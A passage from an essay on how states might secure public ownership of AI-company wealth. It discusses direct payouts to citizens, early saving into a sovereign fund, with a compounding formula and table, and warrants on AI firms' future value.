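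Taxing AI companies creates the same problem, since that money doesn't depend on citizens' work either. A partial remedy is to pay the money directly to citizens, as Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian proposed in 2003 for Nigeria's oil revenue. If an AI fund did this, the government would have to tax the money back to pay for schools or soldiers, and voters would notice. A government with a loyal army could still keep the money, but it would have to take it openly.

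### Before the transition or after it

Waiting can make a stake much more expensive. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025, so $10 billion would have bought about 5.5% of it. At the offer price in November 2026, the same amount bought about 0.9%. But this example relies on hindsight. A state that had bought shares in every AI company in 2025 would also have bought the failures, and market prices normally include the growth investors expect. Buying early pays off only if AI earns its owners more than investors now expect.

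The stronger reason to start early is that a country can still save out of wages. Suppose it puts 2% of its output into a fund every year and reinvests the returns, which exceed economic growth by 3 percentage points. If all capital is worth four times annual output, the fund's part of it after $T$ years is

$$\frac{0.02}{4}\cdot\frac{1.03^T-1}{0.03}$$

The last column assumes that capital then earns 95% of all income.

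| Years of saving before the transition | Fund's part of all capital | Fund's income, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 5% |
| 20 | 13% | 13% |
| 30 | 24% | 23% |
| 40 | 38% | 36% |

In the United States, 2% of output is more than $600 billion a year, so this would take large taxes or spending cuts. A country that began saving after wages had disappeared would have to take the money from capital owners, who would by then be much richer and better able to resist. Trammell and Patel expect that without strong redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to whoever was richest at the transition, or to their heirs. Wossnig also finds that, for a country that imports its AI, waiting does more harm if AI companies' rents grow with automation, because foreign owners then end up with almost all of the country's capital instead of about 70%.

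American unemployment is still around 5%, so most voters do not yet need an income from anything other than work. By the time they do, they might have less power to demand one.

A government could narrow this gap by asking for warrants now. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion gives the public the right to buy shares equal to 10% of its present stock at ten times today's price. If the company never reaches $10 trillion, the owners lose nothing. If it reaches $30 trillion, the warrants are worth roughly $2 trillion, or nearly $6,000 for each American. Companies might accept such terms more readily than a levy, because they would pay only if their value rose more than tenfold. But the public would collect only if courts could still enforce the warrants by then.
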